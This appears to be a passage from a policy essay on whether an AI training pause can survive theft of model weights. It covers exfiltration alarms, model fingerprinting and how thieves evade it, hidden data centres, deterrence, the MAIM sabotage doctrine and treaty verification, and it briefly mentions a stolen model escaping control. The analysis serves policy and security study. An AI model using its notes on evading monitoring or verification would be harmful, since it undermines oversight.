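How much time an alarm leaves to respond depends on how fast the thief copies the weights. If she controls 10,000 servers and each sends out a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be complete before anyone can react. If the transfer takes days or weeks, security staff have time to cut it off. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that leaks lasting months or years may not matter, because the model could be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. That is less reassuring during a halt in training, when existing models keep their value for longer.

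The checks also cover only one route for theft, and don't detect someone who carries out a hard drive or copies the file through an employee's laptop. They assume that the thief hasn't tampered with the logs or the checking server. A change in the server's software, or in what customers ask, can alter the normal rate of mismatches, so the company may have to measure that rate again before trusting the alarm.

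### Recognising a stolen model

If a thief escapes with the weights, the defender can still look for signs of them in other people's models. Sometimes this takes no special effort. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b online, and it turned out to be a company's internal model (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*). A state that stole a model for its own use would be unlikely to post it, and could alter the weights to disguise their origin.

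Researchers try to see through such disguises with fingerprints, which are features that a model keeps when someone modifies it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that feeds the same 200 prompts to the original model and the suspected copy, then measures how strongly each layer changes the model's internal representation of the text. Models that come from the same weights tend to show similar patterns, even after a thief has trained them further, removed parts of them or rearranged their numbers.

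Tang and colleagues tested their method on 56 models from seven families, which gave them 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. It classified every pair correctly. Three earlier methods also recognised all the related pairs, but they identified only 0, 2.1 and 28.6 percent of the unrelated pairs as unrelated. In a conditional pause, each unrelated pair misclassified as related could have led to a false accusation of theft.

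The most accurate of those three had done much better in its inventors' own tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, reported similarity scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. In the later comparison, the same method gave unrelated pairs an average score of 0.75. The newer method's perfect result also comes from its inventors, so a government should want independent tests before it accuses anyone based on a fingerprint.

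A bigger limitation is that both methods need access to the inside of the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a model that has been "released or seized", but a state could keep its copy on its own servers. The main test by Tang and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. A thief could also distil the stolen model into a separate one, which might not carry the fingerprint.

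Other fingerprints need only the suspect model's answers, so a defender could check any model that is open to the public. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), these are less reliable because a model's answers vary more than its weights do. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten such schemes and found that a dishonest host could usually evade each one while keeping the model useful to customers.

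### Looking for the computers

Intelligence agencies can also look for the data centres where a thief might be using the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods including spies, whistleblowers, intercepted communications and analysis of power grids. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts. That is hard to hide on an ordinary grid, but a reactor like those on aircraft carriers could supply it secretly.

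*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites and could trace most of the chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

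Builders can also hide large sites, though with difficulty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers 100,000 H100s on the seabed technically feasible but very difficult, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Satellites would have a better chance of spotting the construction than the finished site. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain than underwater ones.

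All of this helps more against a thief who is building a better model than against one who is only running the stolen copy. Three servers might be enough to run Kimi K3, and they would draw about 34 kilowatts, roughly a three-hundredth of the smallest load satellites can reliably detect. Training a successor takes a large site, but China already has large sites, and satellite images can't show which model is running inside. A large undeclared site would be suspicious in itself during a verified international halt. But if only one company has paused, its rivals' data centres would be expected to be busy, so activity there wouldn't be evidence of theft.

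### False alarms and unwelcome discoveries

A conditional pause can also end by mistake. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a theft during the pause, and the company's alarms catch 80 percent of thefts. If the alarms also go off in 20 percent of pauses without a theft, only about 31 percent of alarms are real, so a company that resumed training at every alarm would usually do so when nothing had been stolen. If false alarms occur in only 1 percent of pauses without a theft, about 90 percent of alarms are real.

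Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer a 1 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm, but only for a single monitor. If a company ran a hundred independent monitors with that limit, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 63 percent.

The company could respond to an alarm by taking the weights offline and investigating before it decides whether to resume. That would identify many false alarms but cause some delay. The evidence will often be ambiguous, though, and opponents of the pause will be tempted to read it as proof of theft, while supporters will be tempted to explain it away. Agreeing in advance on who decides and what counts as enough evidence would help.

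Companies may also prefer not to know about a theft. Brundage points out that a theft can do a company no harm if the public never hears of it, and the incentive to stay ignorant is stronger here because admitting a theft could now start an international crisis. A pause that lasts "while no theft is found" rewards a company for searching badly. The condition could instead require the company to show its alarms work, for example by having outside testers stage thefts and count how many the company catches.

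A theft can be detected without becoming public. National security experts told RAND about state attacks that never became public, so they evidently knew about those attacks. An agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might say nothing, to protect its source. If its government had ordered the pause, the government could respond privately, but a company that had paused voluntarily might never find out about the theft.

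### How soon is soon enough

If the rival works at half the leader's speed, and the leader discovers the theft after 14 days and resumes work at once, the rival is about a week ahead. If discovery takes 122 days, the rival is two months ahead, and if it takes 400 days, more than six months. Restarting also takes time, particularly if the leader has moved its researchers to other work, so a conditional pause is more credible if the leader keeps a training run ready to start.

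Dwell time is counted from the break-in, though, and the copying may start much later. If a spy needs three months to reach the weights and the company finds her after four, only one month of the pause has passed since the theft. Slowing the copying helps even more. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a 125-gigabyte copy takes 125 days, so a spy who started copying on the day she broke in and was caught after the median dwell time of 122 days would be three days short of finishing. But half of the spies in Mandiant's figures went undetected for at least 122 days.

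Detection matters least in a short pause. If a spy broke in on the first day of a six-week pause and stayed hidden for the median time, the pause would end before she was discovered, but the leader would have lost at most six weeks to her. In a five-year pause, an undetected theft in the first year could leave the leader paused for four more years or longer, and discovering it even after 400 days would cut that to 13 months. Detection is therefore most useful in long pauses, which are the hardest to protect by delaying a thief, unless RAND is right that the best spies stay hidden for years.

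Resuming also does little good while the thief is still in the network, because she can copy the next model too. The company first has to find out how she got in and remove her, which BRICKSTORM's victims often struggled to do. To limit the loss from a theft to a few weeks of lead, a company would have to notice the copying, confirm it, expel the thief and restart training within a month or two. The checks on outgoing answers might detect the copying fast enough, at least if the thief uses that route, but the median espionage victim took four months just to discover the break-in.

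## Reply three: theft can be deterred or made pointless by agreement

A state that could steal a paused company's weights might still decide not to because it expects to fail, fears the response, or has signed an agreement that leaves it little use for the weights. This reply depends on what governments want and what they would risk to get it, so it could hold even if the company's security is mediocre.

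### Denial and punishment

Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty afterwards. He had nuclear strategy in mind, but the distinction fits theft fairly well. An egress limit deters theft by denial, and a threat of sanctions deters it by punishment.

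Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights are worth $20 billion to a state and that half of all attempts to steal them succeed. If each attempt costs $1 billion, the budget RAND gives for a top-priority operation, the average attempt gains the state $9 billion. A threat has to cancel that gain, so the less likely the penalty is, the larger it must be.

| Chance that the theft succeeds | Average gain from trying | Penalty needed if it follows 30% of attempts | Penalty needed if it follows 80% of attempts |
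|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9 billion | $30 billion | $11 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5% | Nothing | None | None |

A $30 billion penalty would require something like a trade war, while sanctions on a few large companies might cost a state $3 billion. Better security therefore lets a government deter theft with a threat it might carry out. But if the thief's government thinks the weights will decide whether it remains a great power, it will value them at far more than $20 billion, and perhaps no penalty short of war would deter it.

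To punish a theft, the victim's government has to know who did it. Fingerprints help only if the government can examine the suspect model, and intelligence agencies often can't reveal what they know without exposing a source. A private warning from one government to another can still be enough, because the thief doesn't need proof of what it did, but allies asked to join in sanctions will want evidence.

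The harder requirement for deterrence is the will to punish a theft. Sanctions also hurt exporters in the country that imposes them, and no punishment recovers the stolen weights. After a theft, the victim's government therefore has strong reasons to let the matter drop, and a thief who foresees this won't take the threat of punishment seriously.

### What Washington did about earlier thefts

After the theft of the personnel office's files in 2015, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect and said American spies would have done the same given the chance. The Obama administration never formally accused China's government or imposed sanctions for the theft. China blamed criminals. If a state can take millions of security-clearance files without visible punishment, a skeptic can reasonably doubt that it would be punished for stealing a model.

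The United States has responded more strongly to spying that helps Chinese companies. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American manufacturers, though none of them has stood trial. In 2015 it signalled that it was preparing sanctions, and shortly afterwards Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement.

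Later penalties were mostly small. In 2021, the United States and its allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a huge hack of Microsoft's email software. Washington charged four people over other hacking but imposed no sanctions on China. It sanctioned a Chinese company in January 2025 over the hacking of American phone networks, and Linwei Ding's business network in October 2026.

The United States punishes some spying, usually by going after individuals and small firms, but it mostly tolerates spying between governments. Stealing a leading model's weights falls into both categories. The weights are a company's trade secret, but a state may want them for its hackers or its army, and the 2015 agreement did not cover theft for those purposes. Washington would probably have to say in advance that it would not treat the theft of weights as ordinary spying.

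The 2015 agreement is slightly more encouraging for a short pause than for a long one. If the threat of sanctions did reduce Chinese hacking, the effect lasted perhaps two years, which is longer than most of the pauses under discussion.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government could also leave the theft unpunished but stop the thief from building on what was stolen. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

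They reason that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whatever happens next. If it keeps control of the AI, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI could destroy everyone. The rivals won't wait to find out which. They will sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that governments only have to recognise it. They set out an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest measures to the most severe:

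| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on employees' devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

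Covert sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck, because training runs are hard to predict even without it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary but that a state couldn't prevent them. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, stresses that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. That makes it easier to apply to theft. Suppose China copied a paused American company's best model and began training a successor. Washington would threaten to disrupt the training without having to prove where the weights came from.

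The threat wouldn't stop China from using the stolen model as it was, but it could slow the improvements that would put China ahead. In the earlier six-month illustration with one theft, sabotage that cut the rival's speed from half the leader's to a quarter would reduce its final advantage over a paused leader from two months to one. A delay like this would still help a pause, and Stuxnet suggests it is about what to expect from sabotage. The worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

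A paused country is also less vulnerable to such sabotage, because it has no large training runs. Its rival could still attack the data centres that serve customers, or targets outside AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not design MAIM to protect a pause, and they reject voluntary moratoriums. They argue that armies want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They reserve their threat for bids for dominance, above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. A rival whose human researchers improved a stolen model enough to gain two months would not be making such a bid. MAIM might prevent a thief from turning stolen weights into permanent dominance, but it would do less to prevent an ordinary loss of the lead.

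### What its inventors think about theft

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with the skeptic about security, calling information security that could withstand a superpower "implausible". They would rather companies defend against well-funded terrorists and employees who leak for ideological reasons. Closing every route open to a top state could take years of extreme effort. They think it would also mean removing many of the companies' Chinese researchers and moving everyone else to an isolated site.

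They don't draw the skeptic's conclusion, because they think a superpower stealing AI is tolerable. They worry more about the public release of a model that could help build biological weapons, since terrorists are more likely than governments to use it for that. They want the superpowers to compete over chip factories and drones instead of trying to be the only state with capable AI. On this view, theft is a smaller disaster than most people who cite China assume, whether or not anyone pauses. That will not persuade someone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

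They do suggest one way to deter theft by denial. A company could announce, truthfully or not, that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, so anyone who stole and used them might be open to attack. The announcement would exploit the distrust that Lohn expects China's government to feel towards foreign models. A thief who can't rule out a backdoor might keep the model away from weapons and important networks. But the announcement could also worry paying customers, and it would do little to discourage a thief who wanted to study the model or use it for tasks whose results experts can check.

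### Red lines and escalation

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI development has no clear red lines and rivals can see little of it. A victim of sabotage may also not know whom to blame, or may be unable to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. MAIM also doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of sabotage itself deters.

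The power grid is a generous comparison, because everyone would notice if it went down. A company could move in secret from AI that does most of its research to AI that does all of it, with no obvious moment of change. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that the last stage could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years according to most projections, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if they could check on each other.

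An objection from a RAND group led by Iskander Rehman matters more for theft. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so if the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that tries anyway, since it must spend money on defence and has reason to choose less alarming methods. A state that presses on through repeated warnings also reveals its intentions. This is a fair reply for a dangerous project, but in making it Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the threat might not deter. A thief with a finished model has even less to lose, because it would keep the stolen copy even if rivals sabotaged its next training run.

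Rehman's group also fears that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think the group mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that the race to superintelligence creates the risk of war whether or not anyone names the standoff. They want governments to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

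They are probably right that the danger exists already. But a paused country that carried out its threats would be attacking a rival's laboratories for continuing work that it had only recently stopped doing itself, and that the rival had never agreed to stop. Unless the two had a treaty, much of the world would probably see the saboteur as the aggressor.

### Secrecy blinds both sides

To sabotage a project, a state has to know that it exists and how far along it is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard this is. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than they expected.

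False alarms and missed threats would both be dangerous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what turned out to be an ordinary national cloud service, or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. Work spread across many companies and sites makes both errors more likely, as does deliberate disinformation.

Arnold also points out that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. A spy who can report that an American company has not begun to automate its research can probably copy some of that research too. This makes MAIM awkward to use against theft, because it works best when each side tolerates the other's spies, and the security measures that protect a pause are meant to keep spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, as the United States and the Soviet Union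 agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles.

A paused company that followed the SL5 standard would alarm the Chinese government, because it would have moved its best models into shielded buildings with no outside connections, where outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a similar problem for the United States. Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model, and the US president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese company using it. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its main AI site from outside networks.

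Better security is partly compatible with openness, though, because an inspector needs to know what a building's chips are doing but doesn't need a copy of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code at a site and report only whether the site was keeping to agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. Until something like it works, a government has to choose how much secrecy to give up in exchange for reassurance, and the choice is easier if the other side is giving up the same amount.

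### Agreements that would make stolen weights less useful

Suppose the United States and China both accepted limits on large computing sites and let each other check compliance. A state could still steal and run model weights, but it could not openly train a better model from them, so theft would no longer be an easy way to take the lead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction, published a detailed draft of such a treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in declared, monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models. Members could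 enforce the treaty by disabling a violator's AI facilities, by force if necessary, an approach similar to MAIM.

For theft, the most important rule is a separate, tighter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of a finished model. Without it, a thief could start from weights trained before the ban and use the whole general limit to improve them. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about six months to reach the tighter limit and five years to reach the general one. A thief whose cluster stayed below the size at which monitoring begins could therefore do only a modest amount of further training.

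The limit on unmonitored chips would also cover some uses of a stolen model. The three servers that might run a stolen Kimi K3 would hold 24 H100s, so the draft would require their owner to declare them.

In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends a different agreement, under which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A restricts better algorithms more than computing power, and the world keeps building data centres. Plan A is meant to let research on controlling AI get ahead of research on making it more capable. One reader thought the plan assumed that the agreement would eventually collapse, which would make the time before the collapse its main benefit.

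According to a critic who quotes it, Plan A requires "the ideas themselves" to be "totally transparent to the public", so nobody would need to steal them. Openness also makes secret progress harder, because a laboratory that suddenly did much better than the published methods allow would attract attention. The critic thinks this openness is reckless, since researchers who talk freely might find a method so efficient that it produces superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic would instead restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

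Another participant in the discussion pointed out that, under that alternative, both governments would learn of any very efficient method at the same moment, and each could then secretly use it. The deal would survive only if each government was so afraid of losing control of the AI that it refused to build it even when it could cheat unnoticed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied to the critic that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

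### Pausing first, and what to do if talks fail

Lifland wants the United States to pause before it has a deal, and then to seek either Plan A or a treaty like MIRI's, which the group calls Plan S. If the talks fail, he favours resuming work slowly, which is Plan B.

The order matters for theft because the United States would be most exposed during the talks. It would already have stopped, China would not have promised anything, and a thief could use what it had stolen throughout the negotiations. The leader in the earlier illustration would keep its lead through 18 months of talks if nobody stole anything. But if the rival stole the model on the first day, it would be ahead as soon as it improved the copy. A thief would then have reason to drag out the talks, so setting a deadline in advance would help.

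Theft would also weaken the American position in the talks, because China has more reason to accept a mutual halt while it is behind and short of chips than it would if it had a copy of the best American model. But a government caught stealing during negotiations would look determined to race. American negotiators could say at the outset that they would interpret a theft that way, and that it would trigger Plan B. The United States would want to carry out this punishment, unlike most sanctions, because resuming work would by then serve its own interests.

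### The September 2026 hotline

The two governments took a small step towards talking during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

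It grew out of an American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as coming amid accusations of AI theft. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

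The public knows little else about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no statement of who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The next round of talks was due in November, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described it as set for that month. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system.

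Nothing announced so far limits training, allows inspections or forbids theft. A channel for reporting accidents with one's own models doesn't help against a thief, who won't report the theft. It could help in a crisis caused by a theft, for example if a stolen model escaped the thief's control or one side needed to explain that a cyberattack on a data centre was not the start of a war.

The White House also seems wary of going much further. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A treaty that put inspectors in American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position, so a verified halt faces political obstacles in Washington as well as Beijing.

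### Secret sites and a few servers

The skeptic can answer that an agreement binds only the sites that inspectors can find. Satellites may miss a site with up to about 10,000 H100s. Such a site could perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, about 60 times MIRI's general limit and 600 times its limit on further training. With stolen weights, it could use all of that computation to improve one of the best models in the world, instead of using most of it to catch up. A verified halt therefore makes a stolen model more valuable to a cheat, because everyone else has stopped improving theirs.

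Hidden sites would also become more dangerous with time. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, then after five years 10,000 chips could do what takes about 1.8 million today, more than OpenAI now has. An agreement that only counted chips would gradually stop working. This is why MIRI would ban some research and the AI Futures Project would slow the improvement of algorithms. One participant in the discussion of Plan A guesses that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, limits on big sites would by themselves slow much of that progress, but if the share is much lower, they would slow it less.

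Verifying an agreement would not require satellites to find every site. If both governments tracked chips from the factory onwards, they would notice ten thousand missing, and a project of that size needs engineers, any of whom might talk. The weak point is the hardware that already exists, especially the chips smuggled into China. Inspectors would have to locate most of them before they could trust the count, so cheating would be easiest in the first year or so.

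A cheat would also have to consider what would happen if the other side found out. The United States could resume work with more than a hundred times as many chips as the hidden site, and might sabotage the site. A rival that expected this might decide that secretly gaining a few months was not worth the risk. The exception is a model that could improve itself so fast that a few months would be enough, the case that most worries Hendrycks and the AI Futures Project.

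Inspectors would not reliably find three servers in a basement, even if the rules required their owner to declare them. A state could use those servers for years to attack foreign networks with a stolen model, and neither deterrence nor a treaty offers much protection against that. But three servers can't train a successor to a leading model in any useful time, so this kind of theft does harm without changing who is ahead.
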